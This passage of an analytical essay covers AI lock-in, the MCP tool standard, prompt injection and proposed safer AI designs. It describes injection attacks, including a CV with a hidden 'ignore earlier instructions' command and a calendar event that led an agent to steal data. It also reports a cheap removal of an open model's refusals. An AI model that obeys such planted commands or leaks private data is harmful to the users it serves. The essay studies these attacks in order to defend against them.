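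The main evidence is the brain. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes the cortex as a roughly uniform learning system. A fairly small genome specifies the whole brain, yet that one design let humans learn to farm, do science and build rockets. Byrnes infers that a simple and much more efficient method remains undiscovered. He guesses that one gaming GPU could train a system with human-level abilities, and that getting from a seemingly irrelevant system to superintelligence would then take between 0 and 30 person-years of work, or up to a year for a team of 30.

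A common reply is that the new system would just be another kind of machine learning, so general methods and institutions would carry over. Byrnes objects to "just" because learning systems can differ greatly and the new kind would be much more prone to scheming and deception. Some methods would carry over better than others.

| Safety work | Use if a different kind of learning system takes over |
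|---|---|
| Monitoring written reasoning | None, unless the new system also reasons in words |
| Studying the insides of transformers | Some general techniques, but few specific findings |
| Research on reward gaming | Considerable, if the new system learns from rewards |
| Tests before release and outside evaluators | Considerable, if developers have time to use them |
| Rules that apply above a certain amount of computation | Very little, if one GPU is enough for training |

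Time is the most important condition. Earlier changes in training took at least a year to go from a first result to a product, and companies built the products in large data centres. If the next change is similar, experienced evaluators and incident investigators could adapt, even if they had to replace most of their tests. Under Byrnes's assumptions, however, the system may become dangerous before there is a product to test.

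Those assumptions are speculative. Byrnes concedes that highly profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that were possible many years earlier, but replies that even simple ideas can take a long time to find. For example, researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data before Judea Pearl and others developed a simple framework. Byrnes also expects language models to help find the new method only as ordinary research tools do. That seems to underestimate them, now that unreleased models have helped find weaknesses in widely used cryptography. If AI systems do most of the searching, the companies that own the largest ones are likely to find the method first, and those companies would at least have safety staff on site.

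Research on the alternative is still a sensible hedge, because monitoring written reasoning would be of little use against a system that has none. Byrnes also warns people who see the dominance of language models as the main danger that campaigning against these models could win support for the research he considers most dangerous. Researchers who want to replace language models often describe their work as a route to more controllable or interpretable AI, and Byrnes thinks most of them sincerely believe it.

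## Chat assistants, agents and their connecting standards

The usual way of using a language model has changed about as often as the usual way of training one. When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020, they used it by sending text for the model to continue. To translate a sentence, a developer might send two or three translated examples followed by the new sentence, and the model would continue the pattern. ChatGPT made conversation the normal way to use a model from November 2022, but users still had to act on the answers themselves. Granados (2026) writes in a post for the Agentic AI Foundation that a model without tools suggests a list of steps and "you become its hands", opening the calendar, creating the ticket and sending the email.

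An agent carries out those steps itself. The model writes a request to use a tool, such as a mailbox search. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the text the model is reading, and the model then chooses the next step. This can go on for hours without anyone approving each action.

### What other software builds on

Many chat applications and agents use a request format that OpenAI introduced in March 2023. A request is a list of messages, each with a role label that marks it as the developer's standing instructions, the user's question or the model's earlier answer. DeepSeek, Google and others accept the same format, as does vLLM, a free program for running models. This wide adoption has entrenched the format, but it has also made suppliers easier to replace, because customers can often switch by changing only a web address, an access key and the model's name.

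Connecting models to tools originally required a separate connector for each combination of application and tool, so ten applications and a hundred tools would need 1,000 connectors. With a common standard, each application and each tool needs only one, or 110 in total. Anthropic released such a standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024, according to the law firm Reed Smith. A tool's owner runs an MCP server, a program that lists what the tool can do and carries out requests, and any application that supports MCP can use the tool. This creates a network effect, because each new server makes MCP more useful to every application, and each new application gives tool owners another reason to run a server.

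MCP became the de facto standard in less than a year, according to Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025). TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* lists ChatGPT, Cursor, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code among the products that have adopted it. By July 2026, MCP's main software kits had nearly half a billion downloads a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026), but this overstates the number of users because automated systems download the same kit repeatedly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives a more concrete figure of over 950 servers in Claude's own directory.

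MCP, which Anthropic once controlled alone, now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. A group of core maintainers, including Nick Cooper of OpenAI, decides which changes to accept.

The fifth and latest version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) came out on 28 July 2026 and replaced part of the protocol's core. Previously, a server opened a session with each application, and every later request had to carry the session's number. Now each request contains everything the server needs, so any copy of the server can answer it. Software that relied on sessions needs rewriting, yet Amazon's cloud division, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Cloudflare all endorsed the change. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that breaking changes could once arrive without warning, whereas features now keep working for at least twelve months after the maintainers decide to drop them. The maintainers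 plan to release the next version on 30 March 2027. MCP is not stuck with its first design, although each new server will make another change of this size harder.

Users also build up permissions and histories, which are harder to move to another supplier than software that uses the common request format. An agent may need access to a mailbox, a code repository and a customer database, and somebody has to set up each connection with the right limits. Anthropic now lets a company's administrator approve a connector once, after which employees get it automatically when they first log in. This saves work, but employees may never have decided what an agent can reach. Assistants also store past conversations and use them to tailor their answers.

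### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text, so an attacker can hide commands in a document. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave the example of a recruiter who asks an AI system to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in a CV to ignore earlier ones and approve the application, and the model may follow it.

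SQL injection is an older attack on websites, named after the language of database commands. Sites used to build these commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor could type part of a command and the database would run it. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the role labels, the recruiter's question and the CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. David C thinks developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

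Developers can make prompt injection less likely to work. They train models to prioritize instructions over text in the data that looks like an instruction, mark outside material as data, and try to detect attacks. But a low success rate is poor protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If an injection works 1% of the time and attempts are independent, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success.

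A more thorough repair would conflict with how people use agents, since they often want an agent to follow instructions it finds in a document, such as a setup guide or a colleague's list of corrections. Whether a sentence is a command or data depends on what the user wants, which may not be clear from the wording alone. Developers could design a model with a separate input for trusted instructions, but they would have to train it to respect the separation, and every application and tool would have to label where each piece of text came from. As companies build more software without these labels, they will have more to change later.

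The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) agree that models can't reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's. In March 2026, the MCP blog explained the danger using what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can be tricked into stealing data. Researchers demonstrated this with a malicious calendar event, whose description contained commands that the agent read through a calendar server and carried out with a tool that runs code. Removing any one of the three would prevent the theft, but users routinely combine tools from several servers, so a calendar server's developer can't know whether it will be safe.

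MCP lets servers label their tools, for example as read-only or destructive, and applications should treat unlabeled tools as unsafe. The maintainers call these labels hints, because a server can falsely label a tool read-only and then delete the user's files. Accurate labels could still help an application detect that an agent has read untrusted text, and require approval before the agent sends anything out. GitHub and OpenAI have jointly proposed new labels for trust and sensitivity. The maintainers recommend network controls and sandboxes for guarantees, because these restrict what an agent can reach regardless of the model's output.

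Other structural defences limit what an agent can do after it reads untrusted text. David C favours a rule that an agent processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, an agent that reads emails from strangers can use only the tools a stranger could use.

A 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich divides the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads outside material but can't use tools. Suppose the user asks the agent to send a report to the address in Bob's latest email. The plan is to find the email, extract the address and send the report. Nothing in the email can add a step, such as opening the payroll. The email could still contain a false address, so ordinary software tracks where the address came from and can ask the user to confirm it. The drawback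 is that an agent with a fixed plan can't freely change course in response to what it reads.

Developers began using the Model Context Protocol (MCP) before its security gaps were closed, much as engineers connected the internet's networks first and secured them later. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, developers typically connected a dozen MCP servers to their coding agents before their company's platform engineers could ask questions. Eighteen months after MCP's release, the NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) outlined gaps that operators must close before using it in security-critical environments.

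New versions of MCP can fix many ordinary flaws. The July release, for example, requires applications to check who issued a login code before using it. But the protocol itself cannot enforce user consent or tool safety, according to an earlier specification cited by TechInformed. The security company Akamai, quoted by SecurityWeek, finds that the July version leaves more security decisions to server developers and platform operators.

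AI developers have no complete fix for prompt injection, whereas the engineers who worked on secure routing had one that others needed to adopt. Even a complete fix can spread slowly. Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and websites became safer only after a decade of breaches. David C fears a similar wave of breaches from prompt injection. However, a company that restricts its own agents becomes safer immediately, whatever other companies do, just as a website benefits from encryption even if other sites don't use it. The main obstacle to these defences is therefore the loss of convenience and flexibility, more than lock-in to MCP.

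### What it costs to change supplier

In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) examines why customers stay with American AI companies when cheaper models are available. He writes that a customer who left would lose or have to rebuild, among other things, conversation histories, the set-up of coding agents, MCP connections with their credentials, and prompts and tests tuned to one model.

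As evidence that these costs matter, Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models. Between May and September 2025, closed models, whose weights developers keep private, handled about 80% of the tokens. The closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models with about 90% of their performance. The study estimated that moving use to open models would be worth about $25 billion a year to the world economy.

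That estimate is a poor measure of switching costs. Changing models on OpenRouter is relatively easy, so customers who kept paying more there probably did so for other reasons. The last 10% of performance may matter a great deal for difficult work, and banks and hospitals often need a supplier they can hold liable. Taboga's later figures, which compare all use of OpenRouter with use of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, also suggest that customers can move.

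| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | The four companies' closed models (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

On OpenRouter, use of the four companies' closed models nearly tripled in the first half of 2026, while use of all other models grew more than fifteenfold. Most of the new use went to the leaders' rivals, whereas in Arthur's model all newcomers eventually join the leader. But OpenRouter attracts customers who want to compare models, so its figures are a poor guide to how a hospital that has built one assistant into its records system would behave.

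Investors reacted as if the large American developers were fairly well protected. When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, shares in its Chinese competitors Zhipu and MiniMax fell by 35.1% and 17.1%, while futures tied to OpenAI and Anthropic fell by only 5.0% and 1.8%. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Nvidia's shares had fallen most, by 17.0%, because R1 seemed to show that AI would need fewer chips. Taboga argues that K3 mainly threatened companies that sell a model without the surrounding tools, computing capacity and contracts. But other news also moved markets on those days, so the price changes are weak evidence about switching costs.

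When the price gap between two models is large enough, switching can quickly pay for itself. Taboga quotes one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. If the two do the job equally well and switching takes 100 hours of engineering at $100 an hour, the saving of about $9.50 an hour would cover the $10,000 cost after some 1,050 hours of use. Twenty programmers who each used the model for five hours a day would reach that total in eleven working days. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

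Some American politicians worry about dependence on Chinese suppliers. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026) released a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. In the foreword, the committees' Republican chairs compare these models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

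According to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), the chairs warned that removing Chinese models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The foreword says this about deeply embedded foreign technologies, but it says that replacing AI models "can take months of work". DoorDash, one of the companies the committees examined, had 25 families of Chinese models in significant use, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). DoorDash told the committees that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately.

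The chairs' claim that Chinese models are hard to trace is better supported. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing its origin. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a Moonshot AI model, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. A government that wanted to remove Chinese models would first have to find them. But a supplier can't switch off weights that a customer has already downloaded, so the customer mainly risks losing access to later versions.

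### Which dependence matters for safety

A company can depend on a supplier, on a standard such as MCP, or on autonomous agents as a way of working, and it can drop one and keep the others. For example, a company that moves from Claude to DeepSeek can keep its MCP servers and will probably keep its agents.

Easy switching between suppliers improves safety only if customers use it to choose safer models. Lindy moved to save money, and Airbnb's chief executive called Alibaba's Qwen "fast and cheap", according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. Customers can just as easily leave a supplier whose safeguards get in their way. Bot Mutiny reports an estimate in the House report that it cost $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open model on harmful requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

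MCP makes it easy to assemble a dangerous combination of tools, but applications' dependence on it also lets its maintainers introduce a login check in one place that can reach many of them. If MCP disappeared, developers would connect agents to the same tools in other ways, and documents could still contain commands.

Dependence on autonomous agents affects safety most directly, because prompt injection does more damage when an agent can act without approval. A company could return to human approval, but the labour cost rises with the number of agents. If each agent takes 200 actions a day and a person needs 15 seconds to check each action, checking a thousand agents takes about 830 hours a day, the work of more than 100 full-time employees. If software could reliably pick out the 5% of actions that need approval, about five people would be enough. Defences that limit what agents can do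 could therefore greatly reduce the cost of keeping human oversight.

Many people avoid such limits even when they are easy to use. MCP's maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents see confirmation prompts as friction and that only about 17% of users turn on GitHub's read-only mode.

So far, this looks more like an externality than lock-in. A company can require human approval again without waiting for its competitors, but it would pay for the extra work, while its customers would bear part of the harm from stolen data. Making companies liable for that harm would give them a stronger reason to restrict their agents.

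Companies could become locked in to agents as they redesign jobs and software around them. At Honeycomb, which sells tools for monitoring software, agents already make nearly 20% of the interactive queries. The more companies reorganise this way, the harder it will be for them to adopt the AI without agency that some safety researchers propose.

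## AI designs proposed as safer from the start

Lock-in can have made AI less safe only if there was a safer alternative. Researchers have proposed several designs that rely on an AI system's structure or training to make it safe, instead of on safeguards that developers add afterwards. They range from a system that predicts but never acts to an ordinary language model trained on rewritten text. Nobody is known to have built any of them at the scale of the leading models, so the case for them rests on arguments and small experiments.

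### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions but have no goals of its own. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training a model to please people teaches it to choose its output based on the effects that output will have, which can lead to flattery and unintended goals.

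*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes LawZero's design as a world model that forms theories about the data and an inference engine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would be neural networks, but LawZero would train them from scratch, without the usual sequence of pretraining and human feedback. The training aims at the Bayesian posterior, which weights each theory by how plausible it was before the evidence and how well it fits the evidence.

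Suppose a command might delete customer records. The chance is 0.1% under one theory, which has 90% of the weight, and 20% under another, which has the remaining 10%. The weighted average is about 2.1%, so an operator who blocks anything above 1% would stop the command, even though the risk is below that limit under the leading theory.

Two features of the training should keep goals out of the central component, which LawZero calls the Predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) calls them consequence-invariant training and epistemic contextualisation. Consequence-invariant training gives the Predictor no reward for the effects of its predictions. Otherwise it might learn to forecast a bank run because publishing the forecast would help cause one. Epistemic contextualisation distinguishes facts from people's statements. For example, the Predictor would learn that a salesman called a drug safe, and could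 then judge separately whether it is.

The Predictor could also act as a guardrail for other AI systems. If an agent proposes to install a software patch, for example, the Predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms, and ordinary software compares those estimates with preset limits. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Scientist AI will first be used this way, to monitor systems such as Claude and Gemini. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

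Even an imperfect guardrail could sharply cut the time people need to check agents' actions. Without one, checking the 200,000 actions that a thousand agents take each day would require 830 hours of human work. Suppose 20 of those actions are harmful. A guardrail that catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others would stop 19 harmful actions and about 2,000 harmless ones, which one person could check in a little over eight hours. The guardrail has to be able to block an action, because advice alone may not help. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an agent that treated a risk score of zero as proof that it had met every condition for acting.

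Dung and Mai argue that Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than today's leading models for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a strong reason not to use it. Their deeper objection is that goals may emerge in any sufficiently capable system, whatever its designers intended. In reply, LawZero's *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues formally that a Predictor can forecast what agents will do without becoming an agent itself. It also argues that the constraints that make the Predictor accurate penalize coordinated deception. The argument depends on training coming close to its mathematical target, which only experiments can test.

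LawZero accepts that people could still build the Predictor into an agent. A user could ask which of a thousand possible actions is most likely to make money, carry out that action and ask again. The combined system would then pursue the user's goals, even though the Predictor would have none of its own. The proposal is therefore more convincing as a guardrail than as a replacement for agents. A company could easily add a guardrail, because it wouldn't have to wait for its competitors or give up its current models.

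A guardrail with different weaknesses from existing safeguards would be particularly valuable. Dung and Mai illustrate this with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, but in one case in ten if they always fail under the same conditions. In a theoretical analysis, they find that the cheap methods in use today share almost all their weaknesses because they depend on the same training process, while Scientist AI avoids most of those weaknesses.

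### Guaranteed safe AI

Scientist AI would estimate the risk of an action, whereas guaranteed safe AI would prove a limit on it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out this approach, which combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines precisely what the system must or must not do. The verifier produces a proof, or another quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

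A warehouse robot cart, for example, might have the specification that it must never touch a person while it is moving. In the world model, the cart detects anyone within 5 metres, reacts in half a second and slows by at least 1 metre per second every second, and people walk at no more than 1.5 metres per second. A cart going at 1.5 metres per second travels 0.75 metres before it reacts and 1.125 metres while it brakes. In those two seconds, a person walking straight towards it covers up to 3 metres. Together they cover just under 5 metres, so under these assumptions the cart always stops in time.

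| Cart's speed (metres per second) | Loss of speed each second when braking | Distance closed before the cart stops | Can the verifier prove it safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 4.9 m | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 6.75 m | No |
| 1.5, on a wet floor | 0.25 | 15 m | No |
| 0.55, on a wet floor | 0.25 | 4.9 m | Yes |

The proof in the top row covers every position of the cart and the person in the model, which no number of test drives could do. It does not cover a wet floor, a person who steps out from behind a shelf 2 metres away, or harms that the specification leaves out, such as blocking a fire exit. The designers could assume that the floor is always wet, but the cart would then have to move at about a third of the speed. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends such cautious assumptions where they are feasible.

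This approach could keep nearly all of today's deep learning. A neural network could steer the cart while a short, separate program enforced the speed limit and braking, and only that program would need a proof. The world model is the hard part, particularly if the system has to learn it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), a research agenda, cites work in which researchers could measure the error in a learned model. If a proof limits the chance of failure to 1% in the model, and the model's error adds at most 2 percentage points, the real chance is at most 3%. This limit holds only while conditions resemble those in which the researchers measured the error.

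Critics can reasonably object that nobody has a trustworthy model of the world in which a general assistant acts. Yu (2026) argues in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, that accurate predictions are not enough for safety, because errors can also enter through the system's observations, memory, planning or execution, and can persist when it updates itself. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model need not be complete, because the detail it needs depends on the specification and the use. This is a good answer for a warehouse cart and perhaps for a power grid, but a much weaker one for an assistant that writes to people, because the assistant's effects depend on what those people do next.

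### Networks built for interpretability

An ordinary network connects nearly every number in one layer to every number in the next, which makes it hard to find the parts that perform a given task. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which as few as one weight in a thousand was nonzero. At that sparsity, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has about 1,000 connections instead of a million.

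In one test, the network had to close quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detected a quotation mark, another distinguished single from double, and a later attention step copied the result to the end of the text. These parts still did the task after the researchers removed the rest of the network, and the network failed without them. Across a set of simple tasks, the parts needed for each task were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

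The drawback was that the sparse networks needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary networks of the same ability, so a $1 million training run would cost $100 million to $1 billion. Some of this gap is probably a hardware lottery, because GPUs are much less efficient when the few nonzero numbers are scattered among zeros. Nobody knows how much a better chip would help, since networks with so few connections may also be harder to train.

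Sparse networks need too much computing power to replace leading models, and what researchers learn from small ones may not apply to more complex abilities. OpenAI instead proposes using them to study ordinary, dense networks. Gao's team trained links between a sparse network and a dense one so that changing an understandable part of the sparse network had a corresponding effect in the dense one. The results were preliminary. Less drastic design changes may also help. In 2022 Anthropic altered one function inside the transformer and found that more neurons became easy to interpret, with little loss of performance, although the change may have hidden other concepts.

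### Model raising

Model raising keeps more of today's technology than the other proposals, since it would change only the text a model learns from. Its proponents, Aydin and colleagues, argue that developers teach abilities first and values second for historical reasons. Early models were so limited that developers focused on making them more capable, and when safety became pressing, they added it to their existing procedures. This is a plausible claim of path dependence.

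In model raising, the training text would describe the experiences of a single "I". The text of *Moby Dick*, for example, would follow the line "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*". A biography of a scientist who falsified data would include reflections on how one lie required more. In scripted conversations, the "I" would learn about kindness from a grandfather. Training would start with simple definitions of honesty, move on to cases of corruption and end with dilemmas in medicine or law. Aydin and colleagues hope that values learned alongside facts and skills would be much harder to remove afterwards.

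An existing model would do the rewriting, and the cost looks manageable. MiniMax-M2 was trained on roughly 30 trillion tokens. To rewrite that much text, a model would have to read 30 trillion tokens and write about as many. That would cost about $14 million at 23 cents per million tokens, the average price of open models on OpenRouter in 2025, though better models would cost more.

The proposal came without experiments, but other researchers have tested related ideas. Aydin and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tomasz Korbak and colleagues, in which adding human preferences to pretraining cut undesirable text by up to a factor of ten. In 2025 Pratyush Maini and colleagues trained a small model on filtered and rewritten text, and attempts to make it misbehave succeeded 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8%. In January 2026 Cameron Tice and colleagues added stories about well-behaved AI to the pretraining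 of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The rate at which the models chose harmful options on test questions fell from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect but did not remove it. These models were far smaller than the leading ones, and none of the studies tested the first-person perspective.

Values that are hard to remove would also be hard to correct. If the model that rewrites the text has slightly wrong values, its student could absorb them more deeply than any model does today. Aydin and colleagues suggest combining model raising with later safety training, so that each makes up for some of the other's flaws. But the more firmly model raising fixes values in place, the less later training can correct them. The student could also still imitate bad people, because it has to learn to predict what characters like Captain Ahab in *Moby Dick* say and do.

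### How opaque today's networks are

The case for replacing today's networks would weaken if people could understand them. Researchers became pessimistic about this partly because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as a well-known neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

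In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped to produce some of this evidence, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread it. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. He also retrained the image model with ordinary design improvements from later years, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in the new version. If this holds more widely, networks can be made legible with far smaller trade-offs than Gao's sparse networks suggest.

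Cammarata counts the positive and negative activations of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B separately, and estimates that about 90% of these have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The new estimates are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job.

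Later work supports much of this. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a newer Qwen model, which uses only some of its neurons for each token. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Another model, given a short description of a neuron, could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it, although the comparison passages were random text, which makes the task easier. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons mix unrelated concepts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation is as sparse when described in terms of neurons as when described in terms of sparse autoencoder features.

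*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John". Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Each fact was spread over many neurons, but most of them represented something related to it.

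Understanding individual neurons is still far from understanding a whole model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. An explanation of a large model's answer may therefore have many more parts, even if each part is clear. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, also quoted in *Media Monitor*, thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work internally.

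But the neuron findings are already useful for safety. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviour in models. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than purpose-trained classifiers. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term goal of fully understanding networks towards uses like these, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Today's networks are much less opaque than many researchers thought in 2023, but nobody can yet inspect a leading model and establish how it will behave.

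### What proofs can cover

Formal verification shows that a program has some property for every allowed input, using a mathematical proof that another program checks. It used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described how Anthropic and the verification company Theorem had used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reported that the proofs came to 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library.

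All the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Such tests can miss a rare failure. An input of only eight bytes has about 18 billion billion possible values, and a computer that tried a million a second would need about 585,000 years to try them all. Claude's proofs cover every input up to a set size. They show, for example, that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs in a library first, and some of the bugs it found had gone unnoticed for years.

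Proving that an AI system will act safely is much harder than proving that an ordinary program stays within its own memory. A programmer can state the memory rule in a line or two of logic, and the chip's specification defines what each instruction does. A neural network is also a program, so some proofs about it are possible. For example, researchers can sometimes prove that small changes to a particular picture won't change the label the network gives it. But nobody can write a formula for not helping a fraudster. Whether an email helps a fraudster depends on who reads it and what they do next, so the proof would need a reliable model of people.

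Even for ordinary software, people have to choose the right thing to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that this has become the main difficulty now that AI can write the proofs. They work for a company that sells verification, but the point is sound. They cite an Anthropic engineer who had Claude restate the code of an agent toolkit in a formal language, which led to 16 sets of fixes. The bugs were real, but a proof about the restatement applies to the original only if the two match. Anthropic and Theorem avoided much of this problem by proving properties of compiled code, the form a chip runs.

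Proofs that are easy to produce are most useful for the software around an AI system. A proof could show that an agent's sandbox never connects to an unapproved address, whatever the model writes, but not that the messages the agent sends to approved addresses are harmless.

### Which designs were available

Developers committed to the transformer and today's training methods in stages between 2017 and 2024. This was avoidable lock-in only if a safer option was known and feasible in those years.

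| Design | Known and feasible at the time? | Feasible now? | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | No. Researchers had discussed AI that only answers questions, but had no workable design | Perhaps as a guardrail, from 2027 | A general system as capable as the leading models |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Not for general AI, and proofs about software took years | For simple machines and the software around AI | World models for open-ended tasks |
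| Sparse networks | Known, but far too expensive at scale | Only for small models | Whether new chips or training methods would close the gap |
| Model raising | Partly, since a related method worked on small models by early 2023 | Yes, for one company acting alone | First-person text, and whether the values survive heavy reinforcement learning |

The argument that avoidable lock-in occurred is weak. For the first three designs, developers did not pass over a safer system that they could have built at a useful scale. Model raising comes closest to being such a system, because putting values into pretraining was feasible soon after ChatGPT appeared. But developers have trained many new models since then, and any developer could have tried it without waiting for the others. Some may have done so without outsiders knowing, because developers publish little about their training text.

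Weak incentives better explain the neglect of these designs. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, classified 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Two were about safety by design, while 31 were about improving human feedback, which also makes products more useful. The count leaves out unpublished work. Delaney and colleagues doubted that the companies' incentives to work on safety by design would grow much, and thought progress might be slow without outside funding.

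Like the reactor types that engineers dropped in the 1950s without building them, these designs have never had a full trial, so nobody can say that a safer kind of AI has lost to the current kind. Training a sparse network as capable as today's leading models could cost hundreds of times as much as training an ordinary one, but a developer already planning to train a new model could test model raising for little more than the cost of rewriting the training text.

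## How entrenchment ends and what could keep safer options open

A design that did well in a full trial might still fail to replace the current one. Switching is worthwhile only if the total gain over the years it lasts, with later years discounted, exceeds the switching cost. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, applies the same condition to science, where researchers can keep working within a weaker theory because they would lose more than they gained by changing. Staying is reasonable in such cases. The harder cases are those where everyone would gain from switching but each adopter waits for the others.

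### A hundred users who wait for one another

Suppose 100 users share an old technology. Each gets 5 a year from it, plus 0.1 for every user it has. A new technology gives each of its users 8 a year, plus 0.1 for every user it has. Switching costs each user 10, and both technologies will last another five years. At a discount rate of 10%, a gain of 1 a year for five years is worth 3.79 today.

| Who moves | Yearly value after moving | Yearly value of staying | Net gain per mover over five years |
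|---|---|---|---|
| One user alone | 8.1 | 15 | −36.2 |
| The 49th user, after 48 others | 12.9 | 10.2 | +0.2 |
| All 100 together | 18 | 15 | +1.4 |

None of the 100 moves first, although all would gain by moving together. Once 48 have moved, the rest have reason to follow. But if each of those 48 expected nobody else to follow, paying them to move one at a time would cost about 880, over six times the total gain of 137. Setting a binding date for everyone to move would require no such payments.

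Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right by setting a binding date. In a 1955 referendum, 83% of voters rejected the change, but parliament later ordered it, and the whole country switched on 3 September 1967. A large buyer can do something similar for part of a market. In the example, a government that controlled 48 of the users could start the switch by moving them.

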